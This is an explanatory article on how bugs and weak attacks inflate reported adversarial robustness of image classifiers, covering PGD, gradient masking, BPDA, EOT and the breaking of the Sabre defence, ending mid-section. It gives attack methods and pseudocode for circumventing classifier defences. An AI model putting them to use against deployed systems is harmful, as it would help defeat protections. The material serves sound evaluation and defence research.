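# How code bugs distort robustness results, and what happens when broken defences are patched

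## How robustness to attack is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Since about 2013 researchers have known that a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier put a picture in the wrong class. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and adversarial examples also exist for sound, text and malware. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defences. Some train the network in a special way, some filter an image before the network classifies it, and others detect and reject suspicious inputs.

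Researchers judge a defence by attacking it in code and counting how many inputs the model still gets right. A bug in that code can make the count wrong. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed one line in the evaluation of Sabre, a defence that a leading security conference had accepted, and Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

### The threat model

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker usually aims for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), but sometimes for a particular one (a targeted attack).

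A perturbation budget, written ε, limits what the attacker may do. For images, it usually caps the change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ε is usually 0.3. Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the attacker can therefore brighten a black pixel from 0.0 to 0.3 or darken a white one from 1.0 to 0.7. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example for an image $x$ with true class $y$ if the classifier $f$ gives $f(x') \neq y$, no colour value differs from the original by more than ε, and every value still lies between 0 and 1.

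Real attackers need not respect such a limit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. Anyone trying to refute a defence's claimed robustness must also stay within the budget, because the claim covers only attacks within it. Adversarial examples outside the budget may still be worth knowing about.

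The standard assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, meaning they know the network, its weights and how the defence works. Cryptographers have likewise long assumed that attackers know how a cipher works, since a design seldom stays secret. If a defence draws random numbers while it runs, the attacker knows how it draws them but not which ones will come up.

White-box access helps an attacker little unless the attack uses what it reveals. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. For instance, it may include the defence's filter in the search instead of attacking only the network behind it. Running well-known attacks at their default settings does not qualify, because their designers tuned them on older defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers that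 tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which had already undergone some kind of adaptive evaluation.

### The attack as a search

Trying every permitted image is out of the question. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and within the usual budget each can take up to 17 levels, which gives as many as $17^{3072}$ candidates. Attacks therefore search. They use a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the right answer, and look for the change δ that makes it largest:

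$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

Here $d$ is the number of colour values and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one of them. The standard method for this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the common test. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

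$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the budget or the range from 0 to 1 back inside.

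Suppose an image has two pixels, with values (0.40, 0.04), and ε = 0.10, so the first pixel may range from 0.30 to 0.50 and the second from 0 to 0.14. Let the classifier compute the lead of the right class over the wrong one as $2.4-5x_1+x_2$, and answer correctly while the lead is positive. On the clean image the lead is 0.44. At a random start of (0.47, 0.03) it is 0.08, so the classifier is still correct. If the loss is the negative of the lead, its gradient is (5, −1), which has sign (+1, −1). A step of α = 0.05 leads to (0.52, −0.02). Both values are out of range, so the projection moves them to (0.50, 0.00). The lead there is −0.10, so the classifier is wrong and the attack has succeeded in one step.

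In practice the search is longer. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical current setting of 20 steps of size ε/4 from three random starts, keeping the worst result for each image. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This gave them a reason to trust such a procedure, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

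### Robust accuracy, and why it is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under attack. The phrase covers two quantities. One is the true figure, for which an input counts only if the model is right on every permitted version of it. The other is the measured figure, for which it is enough that the model is right on the one version that some attack $a$ returned. Writing $B(x_i)$ for the set of permitted versions of the $i$-th test input, and 1[·] for a count of one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise,

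$$R_{\text{true}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{x'\in B(x_i)}\mathbf 1[f(x')=y_i]\;\;\le\;\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(a(x_i))=y_i]=R_a .$$

The inequality holds because $a(x_i)$ is one of the permitted versions. Any valid attack, even a weak one, therefore gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after an attack of a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

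Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, stress that a robustness test can only err by underestimating risk, and that testing more images does not remove this error. In ordinary test accuracy, chance errors can go either way and shrink with more images. They call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Such proofs are possible for some networks, but most defences don't have one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so if the proof is sound, the true robust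 accuracy lies between the two figures.

Running several attacks gives a tighter bound if an image counts as robust only when every attack fails on it. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, uses this rule. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 52.4% of images correctly classified under attack in its original evaluation. The best single attack in AutoAttack left 20.44% correctly classified, and the four combined left 18.50% because they succeeded on different images.

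Attack success rate, the other common measure, depends on which images are counted. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly and still classifies 45 of those correctly under attack. The attack's success rate is 50% if only the 90 are counted. The formula in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) counts all 100, which raises the rate to 55% because the ten images the model misclassified before the attack count as successes.

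### Which way a bug pushes the number

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so a bug that weakens the attack raises the measured accuracy and makes the defence look better. In the two-pixel example, suppose a programmer types a minus where the update should have a plus. The first step now leads to (0.42, 0.08), where the right class leads by 0.38, and further steps end in the far corner of the budget at (0.30, 0.14), where it leads by 1.04. The code runs without an error and records the image as robust, although an adversarial example was one step away.

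Other bugs make a defence look weaker than it is. If the constant in the toy classifier is raised from 2.4 to 2.55, the worst permitted image is still (0.50, 0.00), but the lead there is now 0.05, so no adversarial example exists. Attack code that omits the projection stops at (0.52, −0.02), where the lead is −0.07, and records a success even though that image is outside the budget. A scoring script that compares predictions with the wrong labels can also understate robustness by counting correct answers as failures.

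A wrongly reported success is easier to catch than a wrongly reported failure. A successful attack produces an image, so a sceptic can measure its distance from the original and run the classifier on it, whereas a failed attack leaves nothing to check. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats a successful attack on text as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability, but recommends reporting a failure alongside the search procedure that produced it. The first people to test a defence are normally its designers, who welcome a failed attack and so may not look for a mistake. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how they were applied.

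### Gradient masking

An attack such as PGD searches for adversarial examples by repeatedly changing the input in small steps, following the gradient of the model's loss uphill. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient does not lead towards adversarial examples that do exist. The loss may be flat around the input, change in sudden jumps, or slope in the wrong direction. The attack then stops without finding the adversarial examples, even though they are as close to the original input as they would be without masking.

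Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference depended on obfuscated gradients. Some contained operations without a usable gradient, some drew random numbers that made the gradient noisy, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye et al. circumvented six of the seven completely and the other in part, using techniques such as BPDA, which substitutes a simpler function's gradient for a missing one, and EOT, which averages the gradient over many random runs.

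Rounding alone can also cause masking. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. When that probability is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as 1, the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD stays where it started. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network for which the gradient was zero at almost every colour value. An attack on the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of images correctly classified, while a similar attack on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs left 41.16%. Dividing the outputs by a constant restored most of the lost gradient without changing any of the network's decisions.

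### Three kinds of fault

A reported robustness figure may be too high because of a fault in the defence's code, in the code that attacks and scores it, or in the choice of attack. Each needs a different remedy, but people tend to say only that the evaluation was wrong.

When a defence has a bug, its program does not carry out the method described in the paper. For example, a filter might be meant to add new random noise to each image, but its code adds the same noise every time. The result of attacking that program is little evidence of how robust the method is. Reading the code can reveal the bug, but fixing it creates a different system, so the old result no longer applies and the new system has to be attacked again.

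A bug in the attack or scoring code distorts the measurement without changing the defence. The reversed sign and the missing projection above are examples. Another is a fault in DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) objected that it averaged each defence's results over many attacks instead of taking the most effective one. If three attacks leave 90%, 80% and 0% of images correctly classified, the average is about 57%, but the upper bound on the defence's robustness is 0%. Correcting the code shows the effect of this kind of bug most clearly, because researchers can rerun the same attack on the same model and attribute the difference in results to the bug.

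An attack can be too weak to test a defence properly even when its code has no bugs. Uesato and colleagues re-examined a filter that had won a competition for defences. Its designers had attacked the network without the filter, then passed the resulting images through the filter. In a replication of that test, the defended model kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But the filter had a usable gradient, and when Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the filter and network together, accuracy fell to 0%. Checking the original test for bugs would not have exposed the problem, because the code did what its designers intended. Other evaluations stop PGD too soon, after seven or ten steps, and it is not always possible to tell whether the small number was a mistake or a choice.

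In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) built automatic checks for several of these faults and distinguished implementation errors from searches that end too early and from attacks that ignore part of the defence. They caution that passing these checks does not prove a model is robust, much as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

The size of a discrepancy does not identify its cause. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. A replacement attack can show that the old figures were too high, but not how much of each drop came from a programming error and how much from a search that was too weak. Separating the two requires rerunning the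 original code with only the suspected line changed.

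## Errors in the gradient that the attack follows

An attack such as PGD gets its gradient from the same software library that trained the network. The library runs the classifier forwards on the image, then goes back through the operations in reverse order and multiplies their derivatives together, following the chain rule of calculus. If the image passes through a component $h$ before it reaches the network $f$, the derivative for a single colour value is

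$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\frac{dL}{df}\cdot\frac{df}{dh}\cdot\frac{dh}{dx}.$$

If one factor in the gradient is zero, the whole gradient is zero, however strongly the loss depends on the image. A random or badly rounded factor also makes the gradient unreliable. The library usually raises no error, because it has correctly done the arithmetic the programmer specified.

### A rounding step

Rounding is the simplest way to lose a gradient. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a staircase function, $h(x)=\lceil 255x\rceil/255$, which rounds each colour value up to a multiple of 1/255. Adding it to a model does almost no harm, since ordinary image files have only 8 bits per colour anyway. But each stair is flat, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist.

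Suppose we put the staircase in front of the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, in which the right class leads by $2.4-5x_1+x_2$. PGD starts at (0.47, 0.03), where the lead is about 0.08. The computed gradient there is (0, 0), and the sign of zero is zero, so the image never moves and the code records it as robust. More steps cannot help, and more random starts can help only if one happens to land on a misclassified image.

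An attacker can still estimate the slope using finite differences. Moving $x_1$ up and down by 0.01 and comparing the two leads gives a slope of −4.9, close to the true −5. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about a network that rounds its final scores very finely, where the gradient is useless but finite differences still work. However, the method would need 6,144 runs of the network for every step of an attack on a CIFAR-10 image.

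Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets a usable gradient from one forward and one backward run. In its simplest form it uses the real component on the way forwards and pretends on the way back that the component did nothing:

```
q = ceil(255 * x) / 255              # forwards: the real rounding step
g = gradient of L(f(q), y) at q      # backwards: stop before the rounding
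x = project(x + alpha * sign(g))     # use g as if it were the gradient at x
```

In the example, g is (5, −1) and the step leads to (0.50, 0.00) after projection. The correct class now trails by about 0.11, so the attack succeeds in one step against the classifier with its rounding still in place.

Treating the component as the identity function (output equals input) works here because the attack's steps are large enough. A typical PGD step of ε/4 on CIFAR-10 is 2/255, which crosses two stairs, so the staircase's average slope over the step is one even though its derivative at a point is zero. The real component has to stay in the forward run because the gradient should be taken at the image the classifier receives. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the component in both the forward and backward runs was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.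 BPDA also tends to need more steps, since each is slightly off.

The substitute can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers tested it with their own attack and reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% when they also trained the network on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding on the forward run and replaced each digit on the backward run with a ramp that rises once the colour value passes that digit's threshold. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. The identity worked well enough for JPEG compression, which also rounds. Pintor and colleagues attacked a JPEG defence that had kept 74% accuracy against adversarial images made for the undefended network. They used BPDA for the non-differentiable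 parts and a loss that favoured confident mistakes, and accuracy fell to about 1%.

### A saturated softmax

Numbers can also round to zero in components that are perfectly smooth on paper. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

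$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Suppose there are two classes and the right one's score is higher by Δ, so that $p_y=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. In 32-bit arithmetic the numbers just above 1 are $2^{-23}$ apart, so $1+e^{-\Delta}$ rounds to exactly 1 once Δ passes about 16.6. The first term of the gradient, which lowers the right class's score, then becomes zero. The remaining term only raises the wrong class's score, so the attack may move in a poor direction. Once Δ passes about 104, $e^{-\Delta}$ itself rounds to zero and the whole gradient is zero. The first threshold is 7.6 in 16-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit.

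Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, drove networks far past these thresholds. The method trained a first network with its logits divided by a "temperature" T, often 100. That network then labelled the training images with probabilities instead of single classes, and a second network learned from these labels at the same temperature. In use, the second network ran at T = 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network whose logits are divided by 100 during training learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay large when the division stops. On MNIST, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. When logits are this large, a computer rounds the probabilities of the wrong classes to zero and the gradient disappears,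 as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes.

Against defensive distillation, Papernot's own attack, which changes a few pixels completely, succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before the softmax, made two smaller changes to the attack, and reached the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of attempts while changing 4.7% of the pixels. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on a network without distillation. In a later test on 100 digits, Pintor and colleagues reproduced the original evaluation, which gave a robust accuracy of 95%. When they made the attack use the logits directly, robust accuracy fell to about 1%. They also ran one search procedure with two losses, and found that cross-entropy left 99% of the digits correctly classified while a loss computed from the logits left none.

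Taking the gradient from the logits does not always make an attack succeed. The published version of Papernot's attack already did this, but it failed because it gave equal weight to all changes in the logits, including changes to scores too low to affect the probabilities. Distillation magnified that flaw. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner, however, that they had used the softmax output against distilled networks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined another defence, which had one logit near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits lowered its accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The network classified an image by finding the nearest of several fixed target points, and an attack that aimed directly at a wrong class's target point brought accuracy below 0.5%.

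Saturation can happen inside a network too. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks so that their internal units stayed close to fully on or fully off. One such unit is the sigmoid, σ, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and has the derivative σ(1 − σ). At an input of 40, 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ to exactly 1, and the derivative becomes 1 × 0 = 0. Nayebi and Ganguli also tested stronger attacks that ran a standard optimiser for up to 1,000 iterations, but all of them depended on the gradient.

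Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a similar network and found that every element of the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images. A one-step attack therefore returned those images unchanged, and the network kept 96.6% accuracy. They then scaled down the input to each sigmoid, but only while computing the gradient. For example, dividing an input of 40 by ten gives a derivative of 0.018 instead of zero. The original network's accuracy on the resulting images was 1.7%. They did not have the original source code, so they could not be certain that the same weakness explained the published results, though another explanation seems unlikely.

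A very small gradient can stop an attack even if it isn't zero. PGD normally keeps only the gradient's sign, so the gradient's size doesn't matter. In the code for one of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues found a version of PGD that didn't take the sign. The cross-entropy gradient of a confident network is often $10^{-5}$ or smaller, so a step size meant for signs barely changed the image. The paper had reported that at a budget of 0.1 the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on logits. This unusually large gap led Tramèr and colleagues to read the code. The researchers who built the defence said they had left the sign out on purpose.

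*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how common saturation is today. It reports 100-step PGD attacks with several losses on about 30 published models. One network showed the kind of gap that Croce and Hein had reported, with 79.12% accuracy under cross-entropy and 40.07% under a logit-based loss. Rescaling the logits before every step closed the gap. For most of the CIFAR-10 models, rescaling lowered accuracy by only one to three points. Yu and colleagues attribute these drops to reduced rounding error as well, but rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class, so the small differences may have little to do with rounding. On several models, the logit-based loss left accuracy about a point higher than plain cross-entropy did.

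### A logarithm too many

The error-correcting-codes defence, published in 2019, shows how a few lines of code that look harmless can together cause errors. It trained several networks, each answering a different yes-or-no question about the image, and picked the class whose pattern of answers fitted best. It reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues grew suspicious because the paper also reported nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so the classifier would give them all the same answer and be right only about one time in ten. The paper had presented a graph of these results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

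The code contained roughly this sequence:

```
q    = sigmoid(z)          # one value per network
v    = combine(q)          # one value per class
p    = softmax(log(v))
loss = -log(p[y])
```

The softmax begins with an exponential that mathematically cancels the first logarithm, but on a computer the calculation can fail at several steps. If z is 20, the sigmoid rounds to 1 and its derivative to 0. If an entry of v reaches 0, its logarithm is minus infinity, the derivative of the logarithm is 1/0, and multiplying that by a zero from elsewhere gives "not a number". Even $\log(e^{y})$, which is just $y$, fails at $y=100$, because $e^{100}$ is larger than the largest 32-bit floating-point number. An attack step that uses such a value either leaves the pixel unchanged or ruins the image, depending on how the library handles the value.

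Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the extra logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a loss computed directly on the scores. Accuracy fell from 57% to below 20%. Because they made these changes together, the effect of the extra logarithm alone is unknown. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, restarted each attempt five times, and counted a success at any step instead of only the last.

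### Randomness without averaging

Many defences draw random numbers each time they classify an image, so the gradient depends on the draw. Suppose that for some pixel the gradient is +3 or −1 with equal probability. The average is +1, so raising the pixel's value helps the attack, but a single draw has the wrong sign half the time and PGD keeps moving the pixel back and forth. The average of ten draws has the wrong sign only if at least eight of them are −1, which happens 5.5% of the time.

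Expectation over transformation (EOT) is this averaging, repeated with fresh random numbers at every step:

```
g = 0
repeat k times:
    draw new random numbers r
    g = g + gradient of L(f(x, r), y) / k
x = project(x + alpha * sign(g))
```

The method works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Following the averaged gradient therefore increases the expected loss, which is the right objective for an attacker who cannot know the next random draw.

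One defence from 2018 resized each image at random and padded it with zeros at random positions. When its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of these patterns, it kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had fitted its images to the fixed patterns. When they used EOT, which draws fresh patterns at each step, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

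An attack can also fail because it averages the wrong thing. The Mixup Inference defence blended each input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its paper described the adaptive attack in two ways, so Tramèr and colleagues had to read the code to learn which one the evaluation had used. The code ran several separate attacks, each with noisy gradients, and averaged the final images. Averaging images from failed attacks usually produces another image that fails. Averaging the gradients within each step instead lowered accuracy from roughly 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

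A published attack can contain this kind of mistake too. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off some of a network's units and averages the outputs of many runs. Athalye and colleagues reported in 2018 that EOT with ten draws reduced SAP's accuracy to 0%. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written jointly by a defender and an attacker, withdrew that result. Carlini's re-implementation of SAP had left out the averaging. To match the published accuracy on clean images, he had to sample twice as many units as the SAP paper prescribed, which weakened the defence. The attack mostly failed against the correct version, reaching a chosen class less than 50% of the time even after 10,000 steps.

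However, a revised attack did break SAP. Adversarial examples made for the plain network, with no units switched off, fooled the defended one 70% of the time, which suggested that the attack would work better if it followed the plain network's gradient. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the random switching on the forward run and left it out on the backward run, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original conclusion was right even though the experiment behind it was flawed, and they found the error only because both sides had released their code.

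### Replacing a gradient that already worked

The SAP attack used BPDA on a component that already had a gradient, which helped because the true gradient was noisy and hard to follow. Dhillon and Carlini warn that in many cases BPDA weakens an attack, because it deliberately applies an incorrect gradient.

Suppose a filter replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit of the first filtered value and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The true gradient, which accounts for the averaging, is (1, 1), so the attack brightens both pixels by α and the loss rises by 2α. The identity shortcut ignores the averaging and gives (3, −1), so the attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by α. The filter's output depends only on the sum of the two pixels, so these changes cancel and the classifier receives the same image as before. The attack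 could have used the true gradient here, because the filter is differentiable.

Wrapping BPDA around such a component can make a defence look strong even when the defence itself has no fault. The evaluation of Sabre did this. It is therefore worth checking first whether the approximation is needed. For example, a 2018 defence that compressed images with a Fourier-type transform used only differentiable operations. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote it in a library that computes derivatives automatically and ran an existing attack through the whole pipeline. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended network.

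An attack on a randomised defence can also be too weak because it doesn't average the gradient over the randomness. ME-Net, a defence from 2019, deleted random pixels and then reconstructed the image. Its original evaluation approximated the gradient of both operations with that of the identity, even though pixel deletion is differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this was too coarse. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%, but also narrowing the approximation to the reconstruction alone made the attack slightly weaker.

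Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared the two kinds of gradient on a range of "purifiers", which clean an image before a classifier sees it. These included simple blurring filters, JPEG compression, and diffusion purifiers, which add noise to the image and then use a generative model to remove it. They also mapped how each purifier responded to small changes. The filters and JPEG left a clean image largely unchanged, while the diffusion purifiers restructured it noticeably. They conclude that the identity approximates the filters fairly well but diffusion poorly.

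Wang and colleagues' attack results support this, with some complications. They made all the adversarial examples on one fast diffusion purifier and then tried them on the others, so the figures do not measure how BPDA performs directly against each defence. But two of the attacks used the same purifier, budget, number of steps and EOT averaging, and differed essentially only in the backward pass, where one used the identity and the other used the purifier's true gradient. The table gives the share of 500 images that each attack got misclassified at ε = 4/255.

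| Purifier under attack | Identity gradient (BPDA) | True gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion (diffusion) | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 64.0% | 91.2% |

The identity gradient did worse in every row, lowering the attack's success rate by about 15 points against the two filters and almost 48 against DiffPure. Simple and diffusion purifiers don't divide cleanly, though, since BPDA did better against SSNI than against JPEG. Someone who had tested DiffPure with BPDA alone would have seen 84% of the images survive and might have mistaken the effect of a bad gradient for robustness in the purifier.

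### Long chains of computation

Diffusion purifiers, like any defence that feeds its output back into itself many times, have another difficulty because the chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor per round. If each factor is 0.5, the product after 150 rounds is too small for a 32-bit number and becomes zero (a vanishing gradient). If each is 1.5, the product after 100 rounds is about $4\times10^{17}$ (an exploding gradient), and small rounding errors grow along with it.

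PixelDefend, a 2018 defence, used a generative model to rebuild each image pixel by pixel. The paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed end-to-end attacks because of vanishing gradients and the computation they required. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the rebuilding step on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%.

They also describe reparameterisation, which avoids the chain altogether. If a defence moves every image to the nearest picture that a generator can produce, the attacker can search among the generator's own pictures, which the defence should leave unchanged, and no longer needs a gradient through the defence. Defense-GAN worked this way on MNIST, and some of its generator's pictures did fool the classifier. But the defence's search was imperfect and moved those pictures anyway, so the attack failed. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the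 time.

### Bug or design

Masking was plainly an accident in some of these cases and deliberate in others. A redundant logarithm is not added to make a classifier robust, and removing it changes the classifier's decisions only through rounding. The k-winners-take-all defence of 2020, however, was designed to mask the gradient. It kept only the largest outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image made the loss jump. The paper introducing the defence said that this function was chosen to invalidate the gradient, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version also trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

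Defensive distillation falls in between. The code did what the paper described, and the large logits resulted from the method itself, so there was no bug to fix. Goodfellow accordingly defines gradient masking by its effect on the attack, whether or not the defender intended it or knew about it.

The measured accuracy is too high whatever the designer intended. Adversarial examples that the attack misses can still do harm, because attackers don't have to use the gradient that the defence supplies. They can copy the network and leave out the rounding step, rescale the logits, or make their images on another model. Images made for an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced thermometer encoding's accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under its designers' own gradient-based attack.

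Robustness scores computed without running an attack can fail in the same way. CLEVER, the method that Goodfellow criticised, estimates the smallest harmful change to an image from the size of the gradient at random points nearby. With the staircase in place, almost every sampled gradient is zero, so the model receives a high robustness score.

A masked gradient can also damage the model itself. Adversarial training attacks the network at every training step and trains it to classify the attacked inputs correctly, so the network learns little if the attack is weak. In the re-evaluation, thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gave about 50%. ME-Net with adversarial training had 32%, compared with more than 40% for the same kind of network adversarially trained without ME-Net. Repairing the attack after publication corrected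 the published figures, but the networks had been trained against the weak attack and would need retraining to fix the damage.

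## The Sabre defence: four code releases and four breaks

Several gradient errors of this kind appeared one after another in the code of a single defence, Sabre. Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed it as a way to clean each input before classification. Sabre splits the input into frequency components and filters them, and a neural network then rebuilds the input from what remains. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a top computer security conference, accepted the paper for its 2024 meeting.

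Some of the robustness figures in the Sabre paper were mathematically impossible, so Carlini suspected a faulty evaluation and looked at the code. Diallo and Patras released four versions of the code, and Carlini broke each by changing one line. He described the breaks in a blog post and in a short paper, which he first put online on 6 May 2024 and revised on 27 May and 1 July as Diallo and Patras released new code.

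### Release 1: an unnecessary approximation

The first release wrapped Sabre's whole cleaning step in BPDA, which replaced its gradient with a simpler function's, although the step was differentiable and did not need this. Simplified, the original line and the corrected one were:

```
transform = BPDA(clean)      # release 1
transform = clean            # Carlini's correction
```

Carlini reports that with this change, Sabre's accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%. Running the attack for 100 steps reduced it to 0%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

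The correction does not change the defence, because BPDA alters only the backward pass. Sabre classifies a given image the same way with or without the wrapper. In that sense the bug was in the attack, but the faulty line was in the file that defines the model, so anyone who loaded that model and ran PGD from a standard library would have got the same wrong gradient. A second, independent implementation of PGD would therefore not have exposed the problem, though an attack that does not use gradients might have.

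Carlini himself trained at least one of the models he attacked, so some of his figures describe a different network from the one Diallo and Patras tested. This matters less than it did for stochastic activation pruning, because here he ran the defenders' own code, whereas there he had rewritten the defence and made a mistake. He also found an implementation error in one of the baselines in the Sabre evaluation, so the comparison with that baseline is unreliable too.

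### Release 2: a gradient with the wrong sign

When Carlini reported the bug, Diallo and Patras replied that the first release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. Carlini did not object to bugs in research code, particularly code tidied up for release. But the new version also included a component that rounded the colour values, and the paper had not described it.

The code rounded pixel values to whole numbers if the budget ε was 0.08 or more, and to one decimal place if it was smaller. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, every pixel therefore became either 0 (black) or 1 (white), which is called binarisation. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the values became multiples of 0.1.

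Binarisation alone provides considerable robustness on MNIST. Brightening a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 has no effect, because 0.3 rounds back to 0. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can flip, and most pixels in these images are almost fully black or white. Rounding to tenths protects a colour photograph much less. If the colour values are evenly spread, about 63% of them lie within 8/255 of a rounding boundary, so the attacker can push them across it. Each of these values then changes by 0.1, about three times the attacker's limit of 8/255.

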